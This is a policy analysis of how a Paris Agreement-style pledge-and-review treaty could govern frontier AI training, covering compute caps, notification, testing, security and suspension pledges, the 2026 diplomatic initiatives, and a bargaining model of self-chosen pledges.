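# Pledge-and-review treaties for frontier AI training

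## How pledge-and-review works, and where AI diplomacy stands

Pledge-and-review is a treaty design in which each state chooses its own commitment and reports on it. Others review the report but impose no penalty, and the state pledges again after a fixed number of years. The main example is the Paris Agreement of 2015, a climate treaty with more than 190 parties. Some writers now want to copy this design for artificial intelligence, in a treaty that might cover, among other things, the training of the most capable AI systems.

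Companies train the most capable AI systems in very few countries, above all the United States and China, and a treaty without those two would achieve little of its purpose. Either may well refuse a limit set by other states. Under pledge-and-review, each state sets its own limit, which is easier to accept, and this is roughly how the Paris Agreement got nearly every country to join. However, a state can then choose a limit that is very easy to meet.

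### One turn of the Paris cycle

The cycle begins when each party to the Paris Agreement writes a nationally determined contribution (NDC), which sets out what it intends to do about its greenhouse gas emissions. The party sends its NDC to the secretariat of the UN climate convention, which keeps a public register. The contents are almost entirely up to the party. Switzerland, the first country to file in 2015, aimed to halve its emissions by 2030. India instead promised to cut its emissions per unit of economic output by 33 to 35 per cent from 2005 levels, which lets total emissions keep rising if the economy grows fast enough. India added that its goals would cost at least $2.5 trillion and that it would look abroad for whatever it could not raise at home. Most NDCs have some such condition about money, technology or what other states do.

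The party then reports its emissions and its progress towards its NDC every two years. The reports follow common rules so that readers can compare countries' figures. A team of technical experts checks that each report follows the rules, asks about gaps and recommends improvements, but may not judge whether the pledge itself is ambitious enough. Other governments can then question the party. The review ends there, because the treaty requires the whole process to be non-punitive. Private groups such as Climate Action Tracker do judge whether pledges are ambitious enough, and they rate countries by name.

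Every five years the parties also hold a global stocktake, in which they compare their combined pledges and progress with the treaty's goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C and preferably to 1.5 °C. The stocktake does not assess individual countries. The first ended in Dubai in late 2023 and the next is due in 2028. New NDCs are also due every five years, about two years after each stocktake, so governments had the 2023 result when they wrote their 2025 pledges. Each NDC should go further than the one before, an expectation that diplomats call the ratchet.

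Only part of this system is legally binding. The treaty obliges each party to prepare an NDC, communicate it, replace it every five years and report on its progress, but not to achieve what the NDC promises. A government that files nothing is therefore in breach, but one that files an ambitious pledge and reports every two years can miss its target without breaking any rule. The ratchet falls between a firm duty and a voluntary aim. The treaty states that each new NDC "will" go beyond the last, whereas it uses "shall" for firm duties, and no body has the power to strike out an NDC that falls short. Even the firm duties are weakly enforced. Nobody can compel a party to file on time, and most parties missed the February 2025 deadline for the latest round.

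### From Kyoto to Paris

Japan proposed pledge-and-review in 1991, long before the Paris Agreement, during negotiations for the first UN climate convention. Britain and France supported the proposal. Governments had begun to notice that binding limits on greenhouse gases would be far harder to agree on than the earlier limits on sulphur pollution and ozone-depleting chemicals. Environmental groups disliked the idea, and the Climate Action Network, a coalition of them, called it "hedge and retreat". The 1992 convention included a weak version, but three years later, in Berlin, the parties dropped it and decided to negotiate binding targets.

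Unlike the Paris Agreement, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 contained negotiated, binding emissions targets for each of 37 industrialised countries. Developing countries, including China, had no target. A country that exceeded its target had to make up the excess in the next period, plus a further 30 per cent of it.

The Kyoto Protocol is a much stronger treaty on paper, but the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew before anyone could hold it accountable for missing its target. Kyoto's targets covered about a quarter of world emissions in the first period and about 15 per cent in a later round.

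Governments tried and failed to agree on stronger binding targets at Copenhagen in 2009. As a stopgap, Australia suggested going back to voluntary pledges. The conference did not formally adopt the system, but 89 countries, which together produced about 80 per cent of world emissions, submitted pledges. Of these countries, 47 had no targets under the Kyoto Protocol. The parties formalised the arrangement in Cancún a year later. By 2015 it had become the core of the Paris Agreement, though negotiators had quietly dropped the name "pledge-and-review", which still had a bad reputation.

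Even then the United States would not accept a binding target. In the last hours at Paris, its delegates insisted on "should" instead of "shall" in the clause on rich countries' emission cuts, because a binding target would very likely have needed the Senate's consent. Anyone who wants the United States to join an AI treaty will also have to take the Senate into account.

The jump from a quarter of world emissions to four fifths is the best single argument for pledge-and-review, but it only concerns who joins. Joining may have changed little, since many of the 89 may have pledged only what they were going to do anyway.

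### Training runs, training compute and thresholds

Climate pledges are about tonnes of gas. For AI the nearest equivalent is computation, and three terms come up constantly.

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very large set of numbers. A training run is the computation that produces those numbers. Over weeks or months, a developer uses thousands of chips to pass enormous quantities of text, images or practice tasks through the model, and a program adjusts the numbers slightly at each step to improve the model's performance. The result is a file that the developer can copy. Further computation that substantially extends an existing model's abilities also counts as a training run. Answering users' questions is a separate activity that happens after training, often on different machines.

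Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A good AI chip from a few years ago could perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten thousand of them running nonstop at that rate for 100 days would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Real runs get well below that, perhaps half or less.

A threshold is the level above which an obligation applies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, which the ten thousand chips above would reach in under a month even at half speed. Regulators like compute because a developer has to plan it before the run starts, and because chips, buildings and power lines are hard to hide. But compute is only a proxy for what the finished model can do, which is what people worry about. A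 threshold can instead refer to measured capability, such as how well the model breaks into computer systems, but then someone has to test a model that is at least partly trained.

The AI counterpart of an emissions target would be a training commitment, meaning a state's promise about the training runs it permits. The promise could cover the size of the runs, advance notice of them, testing, safeguards or suspension.

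### Proposals for a "Paris Agreement for AI"

People have talked about a "Paris Agreement for AI" for some time, but in little detail. *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, a Harvard International Review essay from about 2025, takes the comparison seriously but doesn't draft a treaty. It attributes the Paris Agreement's wide membership to each country's freedom to set its own target, whereas Kyoto's collectively negotiated targets probably drove some countries away. But according to the essay, some states in the Paris Agreement set goals they cannot reach, and others promise too little because they expect no consequences. Governments also hesitate to criticise one another for missed goals, since this might draw attention to their own.

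The essay is more pessimistic about AI. The United States and China see AI as a contest, and many Americans fear that domestic rules would give Chinese firms an advantage. China would rather write global rules than sign those written by others. The essay also discusses the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024. Supporters describe it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, while critics object to its exceptions for private and military activity. When the essay was written, the United States had signed the convention but the Senate had not approved it, and China had not joined.

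According to the essay, most experts who compare climate and AI would rather copy the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, than the climate treaties. The UN now has a somewhat similar body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. It released a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control in September 2026, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The essay still ends with some support for a broad multilateral agreement, mostly as a signal that diplomacy remains possible. That signal alone would not justify much negotiating effort.

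Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, went further in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026). She takes voluntary commitments, mutual pressure, regular updates, reliable measurement and broad participation from the Paris Agreement, but worries that these are not enough between rivals. The United States and China each believe that falling behind would leave them exposed, which encourages secrecy. AI is also more widespread than nuclear technology and harder to verify. She therefore adds a lesson from nuclear non-proliferation treaties, that states which do not trust each other need testing, limits and verification.

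Palacio's agreement would set common definitions of frontier models (the most capable ones) and thresholds for closer scrutiny. It would make incident reporting mandatory and establish shared evaluation standards and rules for deployment in sensitive sectors. Developers would have to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. Independent testers would examine any system that could endanger cybersecurity, biological safety, critical infrastructure or military decisions. Technical bodies would regularly review these terms and tighten them over time, alongside political bodies "capable of imposing consequences when commitments are ignored". She answers the complaint that this would stifle innovation by saying that nobody would board an aircraft whose safety depended on the manufacturer's goodwill.

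Palacio's list is sensible, but it takes only regular updating and wide membership from the Paris Agreement. Common definitions, mandatory reporting and shared standards are rules that apply to everyone, which is closer to Kyoto's approach. Consequences for ignored commitments go beyond anything in the Paris Agreement. Palacio also gives no figure for her thresholds, and her list includes no explicit promise about the size or number of training runs, so neither text contains a worked-out training commitment. The United States seems least likely to accept the part that Palacio adds to make the treaty credible.

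### Where governments stand in December 2026

Governments have begun to sign joint texts on frontier AI, mostly without the two governments that matter most. On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal in New York. Twenty-two leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), representing the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The leaders want companies to submit to mandatory testing before deployment and to independent evaluation. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross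 capability thresholds. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites.

This is an appeal, and its signatories promise very little themselves. As Hindustan Times (2026) noted, it is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at launch. It also deals mainly with deployment. A test before deployment can take place after the training run is over, when the model already exists and could be stolen.

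Nine more countries had joined by late October, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. By then the leaders had held a follow-up meeting online, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries start with a pilot scheme for sharing reports of incidents and near misses, as airlines do. The scheme would include the reporting part of pledge-and-review but not the pledges.

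On 9 November a smaller group signed the Paris Call, which is unrelated to the Paris climate treaty. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive findings. They also promise strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" throughout a model's life. That includes training, and standards that each country's own authorities set or recognise are similar in spirit to an NDC. The Paris Call is therefore closer to a training commitment than the September appeal is.

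The Paris Call is still a declaration, and verification may be contentious. The French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version of the same sentence omits the word. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French group CeSIA criticized the call as too weak.

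The United States has rejected international control of AI. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the country was opposed to "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, as quoted by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) He added that the technology had some bad elements and that "we have to be careful". But he does not object to every agreement with other countries. Days earlier, the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on securing the supply chains behind AI, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

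Whether Trump's objection applies to pledge-and-review depends on which half of his sentence is the objection. A pledge that Washington wrote for itself would hardly count as globalist regulation, but it might well count as controlling or stifling if it limited training at all.

China's position is less clear, particularly on whether it would accept a slowdown. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Mint, *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). After the talks, he told reporters more or less the reverse, that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress because the United States was so far ahead (Al Bayan, *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*). The claim that China rejects a slowdown therefore rests here on Trump, a rival who has also said the opposite.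 Xi's own reported remarks concern human control of AI and do not mention its pace.

During the September visit, the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Parties to the Paris Agreement, by contrast, know what their reports must contain and when they are due.

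Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua edited for Guangming Online, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump called for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, not for AI specifically. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own (*Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, Rediff, 2026). According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. It also concerns the use of AI in war rather than its training.

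No state appears to have made a treaty pledge on frontier AI training, though this is hard to confirm. Presidents Trump and Xi have not settled their dispute over American controls on AI chips and expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

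## What a state could pledge about AI training

A state could make commitments about at least six things: the size of a single training run, its total training compute, advance notice of runs, testing, security, and stopping training when a model becomes too capable. Some of these commitments would be much easier than others to keep without making anyone safer.

### Limits on compute

The simplest pledge is a cap on the number of operations any developer in the country may use to train one model. The developer calculates the total by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the utilisation, which is the share of top speed the chips reach. The state has to turn the cap into law and give some authority the power to stop a company that ignores it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments make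 access to advanced chips conditional on compliance.

Proposals for international agreements differ widely on how much training compute to allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and found compute thresholds in only four, with outright bans beginning anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest ban would rule out models trained with a twentieth of the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-4, which was released in 2023 and took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Belfield's figures. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found an earlier proposal with a threshold of just 10²¹ FLOP.

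A government could keep this pledge and still host dangerous training, most easily by setting the cap above any training its companies plan. Developers also have ways to stay under a tight cap. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the time of use, lists four that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning (further training) of a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and spending more computation on each answer. If the pledge covers only territory and not companies, a company could also rent a cluster in a country without a cap.

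Honest estimates of training compute can still differ, depending on the utilisation assumed. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's technical report, estimates utilisation from smaller training runs, at about 85 per cent for one stage and 35 per cent for another. In 100 days, ten thousand chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations at 85 per cent utilisation and 3 × 10²⁵ at 35 per cent.

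A cap on national training compute limits the total used by all training runs in a country over a year, so it is the pledge most similar to an emissions target. The government needs figures from all large data centres and has to divide the allowance among companies, perhaps with permits. But a country could cancel a hundred small projects and put the whole allowance into one enormous run, which would lower its total while making its most dangerous model bigger. Companies could also report training as serving users, since the same chips can do both.

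Some proposals also limit a cluster's speed. Two proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, but one permits clusters of up to 10²⁰ operations a second and the other only 10¹⁹. A cluster running at the higher limit would reach 10²⁷ FLOP after about 116 days, and one at the lower limit after more than three years. A speed limit mostly delays a banned run, which is useful if other governments use the extra time to respond.

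### Notification, testing and security

Under a notification pledge, a state counts its planned training runs above a threshold and the days of warning it gives other governments. A regulator must require companies to report their plans, and a ministry must pass the reports on to those governments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence, has drafted a binding treaty on training. In MIRI's *Summary* of that draft, the United States and China notify each other of major runs as an early step, before any limits. Starting with notice seems about right, because it is a small burden and gives diplomats something definite to discuss.

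But notice alone doesn't make a run safer. A government could send it the day before the run begins, or describe the run too vaguely to be useful. Belfield treats notice as a first step. Regulators would later require a written case that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually approve individual runs in advance, as they do with rocket launches.

Testing is more ambitious and harder to define. Before a run there is no model to test, so a pledge of "testing before training" must mean a risk assessment based on forecasts and on earlier or smaller models. During the run, the developer periodically saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which testers can examine. Reviewers can count the tests, the checkpoints and the results that would stop the run. A state needs a competent testing body with access to the model and the right to publish or pass on its findings.

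The tests are still immature. As Scholefield and colleagues explain, small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can anticipate every dangerous ability. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one which passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. A government that wanted reassuring results could choose narrow tests or make little effort to draw out the model's abilities. It could also run excellent tests and let training continue regardless of the results.

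Testing is nevertheless the pledge closest to current diplomacy. Before the Shenzhen summit, Scott Bessent said that the US–China talks aimed to share good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Six American companies have also signed an AI accord with the Trump administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Washington could easily turn these commitments into a pledge, but it would be pledging what its companies had already agreed to do.

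A state could pledge that its developers will meet a security standard to prevent the theft of model weights. If someone steals a model's weights, the safeguards of the country that trained it no longer matter much. Belfield describes a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, that runs from SL1 to SL5 according to the attackers a developer could probably withstand. SL3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and SL5 is meant for attacks by capable states. No company met SL3 when Belfield wrote in September 2024. To pledge a level, a government would have to write the standard into law, inspect the sites and, at the higher levels, have its intelligence services help companies.

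States would probably like this pledge because it protects their own lead. They could also easily comply in name only, for example by inspecting the main data centre and ignoring the contractors who have access to it. The pledge does nothing about a dangerous model that never leaves its developer's servers.

### Suspension at a capability threshold

A state could instead promise to halt a training run when the model shows a specified ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help. This pledge is the closest to what people fear. It relies on tests of the model's abilities, so it has all the weaknesses of those tests. It also requires an official with the legal power to stop a very expensive run quickly, perhaps on disputed evidence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sees capability limits as a possible alternative to compute limits,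 but notes that nobody has a definition of capability levels that would hold up against determined attempts to evade it.

A government could set the threshold in its pledge so high that no model will reach it for years, or leave the measurement to the developer. It could also pledge to suspend only the model's release and let training continue. The Paris Call of November 2026 shows how loose such a promise can be. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), developers promised to provide ways to interrupt their models, but the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

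A suspension also needs a rule for when it ends, since a pledge without one might commit a state to only a week's suspension. Finke compares several such rules. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but has little to do with whether the danger has passed. A requirement of progress in safety research and public preparedness is more closely tied to the danger, but the parties could argue for years about whether they had met it.

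### What the pledges would add up to

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same warming effect wherever it is emitted, and warming depends roughly on cumulative emissions, so a stocktake can add up countries' nationally determined contributions (NDCs).

A hundred training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP total 10²⁶ FLOP, but they produce a hundred small models, not one large one. If nine states keep their runs below 10²⁵ FLOP and a tenth state trains a dangerous model with 10²⁷, the nine states' restraint achieves very little. Economists call this a weakest-link problem.

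The total amount of training still matters a little. If each of ten large runs carried an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster (an invented figure), the chance of at least one disaster would be about 9.6 per cent, compared with about 4.9 per cent for five runs. Experiments also use compute, and they produce better methods that later let others train the same model with less compute. One collective goal could therefore be a world budget for training compute, shared out like a carbon budget. This would slow AI development, but a state could still use its whole share on the one run that everybody fears.

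A ceiling on the largest training run anywhere in the world fits the problem better, and the parties could check each pledge against it separately. But every frontier state would have to take part, and the parties would have to revise the ceiling constantly. A ceiling on capability would need less revision because it refers to the danger itself, but the parties would have to agree on how to measure capability, and no reliable measure exists yet.

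The parties could also aim for full coverage, meaning that every run above a threshold, in every country, goes through notice, testing and security checks. A stocktake could report the share of known runs that have done so, such as 14 of 20. Full coverage is the most plausible first goal for a pledge-and-review treaty because it doesn't require rivals to agree on how much AI progress is too much, though it would not stop a dangerous run that had gone through all the steps. The parties could later set a ceiling on the size of the largest run.

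### How a fixed cap loosens

Suppose a state pledges to permit no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP and keeps its pledge. Developers meanwhile improve their methods and data, so they need less computation each year to train a model of the same ability. If the requirement falls threefold a year, then after two years a run of 10²⁶ FLOP can produce a model that would have needed 9 times as much computation at the start. If it falls sixfold a year, the factor is 36. To keep the permitted ability constant, the state would have to lower its cap after two years to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first case and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in the second. Over five years, the interval between pledges under the Paris Agreement, the factors would be 243 and 7,776.

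The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues on the pre-training of language models from 2012 to 2023. (Pre-training is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which the model learns from huge quantities of text.) The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combines results from 38 tests and 179 models into a single scale of ability. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, each built to one recipe, the paper found that a model gains about 0.168 points when the natural logarithm of its training compute goes up by one. Frontier models were gaining 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra compute explained. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e to the power of 1.77 is about 6. The three families gave very different slopes, so the plausible range runs from no improvement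 to 50-fold a year.

Other estimates are lower and higher. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses experiments with individual innovations to estimate a 2.1-fold gain a year. Gundlach, who co-wrote it, gets only 1.6-fold in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* when data and model size stay the same. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives about 3.5-fold from the length of the tasks that models can complete. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure for how quickly developers match an ability that someone else has already reached. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists the many faults of published estimates, which range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its author guesses 10-fold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

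| Source | Yearly gain | What it covers | Effect on a fixed cap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | Training with fixed data and model size | 2.6× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1× | Pre-training | 4.4× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | Training, including later stages | 12× |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | Ability across many tests | 36× |
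| Epoch AI | 10× | All training, as a best guess | 100× |
| MIRI | 16–60× | Catching up with earlier models | 256–3,600× |

The six estimates are not independent. Ho led the work behind the sixfold figure and also wrote the Epoch AI survey, and several of the estimates use the same data on training compute. The low estimates leave out most of the gain from better data, which Epoch AI considers a large part of the overall gain. The high ones may include models trained on the outputs of bigger models, a technique called distillation. If every country kept to the cap, there would be no new bigger models to learn from.

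A cap on compute might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88 per cent of the gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale) to changes that help more as runs get bigger, so some of those gains might not appear without growth in compute. However, the experiments were tiny, mostly below 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI rightly warns against extrapolating from them to frontier models.

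Progress could speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this with a fixed stock of chips and finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves. A cap on compute alone would not rule out such an acceleration.

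Even at a rate of 1.6-fold a year, a cap left unchanged for five years permits the equivalent of ten times as much computation at the end as at the beginning. Any pledge with a numerical cap therefore needs a date for lowering it. Heim and Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, think governments may need to revise thresholds every couple of months.

Belfield expects reporting thresholds to rise over time, so that only developers of the few largest models have to report. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the threshold must fall once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. Both can be right, because a threshold that follows the frontier rises, while one that follows a particular danger falls. A state should specify which kind its pledge contains.

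### Compute after pre-training

Much of the recent improvement in AI comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards good results. A cap that counts only pre-training would not limit this stage. Including it in the count is fiddly but possible. *Thomson* follows the European Commission's guidelines and counts its reinforcement learning stages, along with the 32 extra chips per stage that ran another model to grade the answers. MIRI's draft treaty goes further and sets a separate, lower limit on training after pre-training.

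Computation at the time of use is harder to cover in a pledge about training. A model can attempt a problem many times, or reason at length, before it answers. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass may need only 10²⁴ when it can make repeated attempts. It also finds that none of the threshold laws it examined imposes any duty tied to compute at the time of use.

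*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and compute at the time of use. If the weights were equal, a hundredfold increase in compute at the time of use could offset a hundredfold cut in training compute. This sum would be a poor unit for pledges because users decide how much compute to spend on an answer long after the training run is over. A more practical approach would keep training compute as the unit and require testers to give the model a generous compute budget for each task.

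### Baselines and conditions

An absolute pledge sets a fixed number, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. A relative pledge sets a target measured against something else, usually a past year or a forecast. A conditional pledge depends on what other states do or pay for. The first climate pledges mixed all three types, and readers struggled to compare them.

For 2030, the European Union promised to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990, while Japan promised 26 per cent from 2013. Japan's emissions were high in 2013 because it had closed its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident and was burning more fossil fuel. Measured from 1990, its target was a cut of only about 18 per cent. Russia pledged to stay 25 to 30 per cent below its 1990 level, but its emissions had already fallen about that far after the collapse of Soviet industry. Indonesia promised to stay 29 per cent below its own forecast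 for 2030, or up to 41 per cent below with foreign help, so a higher forecast would make its pledge easier to meet.

States pledging to limit AI training would have the same choices of baseline, but the numbers would be larger. The computation used in notable training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. On that trend, a state whose largest run so far used 10²⁶ FLOP would reach 1.6 × 10²⁷ in two years. A pledge to stay 50 per cent below trend would still permit 8 × 10²⁶, or eight times the current level. If efficiency also tripled each year, the permitted run would be equivalent to 72 times the current one. A past year would be no safer as a baseline, because a government that expected negotiations could encourage one huge run first and then pledge reductions from that level.

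Conditions make pledges even harder to compare. Around the Copenhagen conference, the EU offered to cut its emissions by 20 per cent by 2020, and by 30 per cent if other rich countries made comparable efforts, but it never adopted the higher target. Many states would attach similar conditions to AI pledges, because a rival's restraint matters even more in AI. If each state waits for the others, none will act. A condition works better if it specifies which state must act, what it must do and by when, and if part of the pledge applies regardless.

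In 2018, climate negotiators agreed that countries must explain the reference year, assumptions and methods behind their future nationally determined contributions (NDCs). An AI treaty could go further and require every pledge to include an absolute figure in a common unit, along with anything else the state wants to add.

### Thresholds already in law

Existing laws already partly share a unit for pledges, cumulative training compute. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies from 10²⁶ operations and explicitly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It places heavier duties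 on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶. An executive order by President Biden set a US federal reporting threshold of 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

None of these laws caps training, and about 30 models had already passed the European threshold by 2025, according to MIRI. But companies already calculate their training compute, and American and European regulators understand the measure. A treaty could use the existing thresholds of 10²⁵ operations for notification and 10²⁶ for stricter duties. The parties would still have to agree on what to count, including the computation used to generate synthetic data (training material that other models produce) and to run the models that grade answers.

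### A specimen pledge

The following paragraph is an invented illustration, with two imaginary states. It combines a falling cap with duties that apply unconditionally.

> *This pledge is illustrative.* From 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2029, State A will permit no training run above 10²⁶ FLOP in its territory or by any company with headquarters there. The count includes pre-training, reinforcement learning, the production of synthetic data and any models that grade answers during training. The cap does not depend on State A's past or projected use. On 1 July 2028 it will fall to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on the assumption that training efficiency triples in a year. State A's regulator will give the other parties 60 days' notice of every run above 10²⁵ FLOP, will test the model at least twice during the run, and will suspend the run if the model can break into a well-defended computer network without human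 help. The run may resume only after independent testers confirm that the agreed safeguards work. The cap applies while State B keeps a cap no higher than State A's. If State B raises or exceeds its cap, State A may lift its own after four months' notice. State A will still give notice, test models and suspend runs as pledged, whatever State B does.

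## How self-chosen pledges affect ambition and membership

The economist Bård Harstad has modelled the trade-off between weak pledges and wide membership in pledge-and-review treaties. In his model, the extra members can more than make up for the weaker pledges if there are enough states worth recruiting, which may not be the case for frontier AI.

### Bargaining over one's own contribution

In *A theory of pledge-and-review bargaining*, Harstad (2022) models negotiations in which each party proposes only its own contribution, whereas in conventional bargaining a negotiator proposes a complete deal, in which each side's concession depends on the other's. All parties announce their pledges at the same time, then vote on the whole set. The pledges take effect only if everyone accepts them. Otherwise, the parties have to start again after a delay that leaves each of them worse off.

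Suppose everyone knows exactly how much everyone else would lose from a delay, and that one government would lose 5 per cent of its gain from the deal (an invented figure). That government will accept any set of pledges worth at least 95 per cent of what it expects from the next round, so its partner can safely pledge slightly less than expected. The lower pledge then becomes the expected one, and the partner can reduce it again. Under these conditions, no set of pledges that benefits everybody is stable, and the natural outcome is that each party does what it would have done without a treaty.

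Uncertainty about partners' patience leads each party to pledge more than it would do alone. A government's patience depends on elections, crises and other demands on its attention, which nobody can fully foresee when announcing a pledge months before the vote. There is always some chance that a partner will be patient enough to reject even a slightly disappointing pledge, so each party must weigh what it gains by pledging less against the risk of rejection. This requires no goodwill between the parties, which is useful if they are rivals.

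Harstad expresses the result as a weight, w, which is how much a party counts a partner's gains relative to its own when it chooses its pledge. At w = 1 it counts them equally, as similar parties do in the standard theory of conventional bargaining. At w = 0 it ignores them. When party i chooses its pledge, the weight it gives to partner j is

w = (ρᵢ / ρⱼ) × fⱼ(0) × E(θᵢ | θⱼ = 0).

Here ρ is a party's average impatience, the rate at which it loses value by waiting. A random multiplier θ, averaging 1, raises or lowers that impatience in each round. The middle term, fⱼ(0), is the probability density of θⱼ at zero, which measures how likely the partner is to lose almost nothing from a delay. The last term is party i's expected impatience when that happens.

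If θ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2, its density is one half, and so is w for two equally impatient parties with unrelated shocks. No symmetric distribution with a single peak gives them a higher w. In the basic model, only the chance that delay does almost no harm matters. If every government were sure to lose substantially from delay, uncertainty about the size of the loss would not raise the pledges.

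Correlated shocks lower the weight because a party cares less about a rejection that comes when it can easily wait. If two governments always became patient at the same time, the last term would be zero and so would w. Differences in average impatience also affect the weights. With θ spread evenly from 0 to 2, a party that is twice as impatient as its partner gives the partner a weight of 1 and receives a weight of only a quarter.

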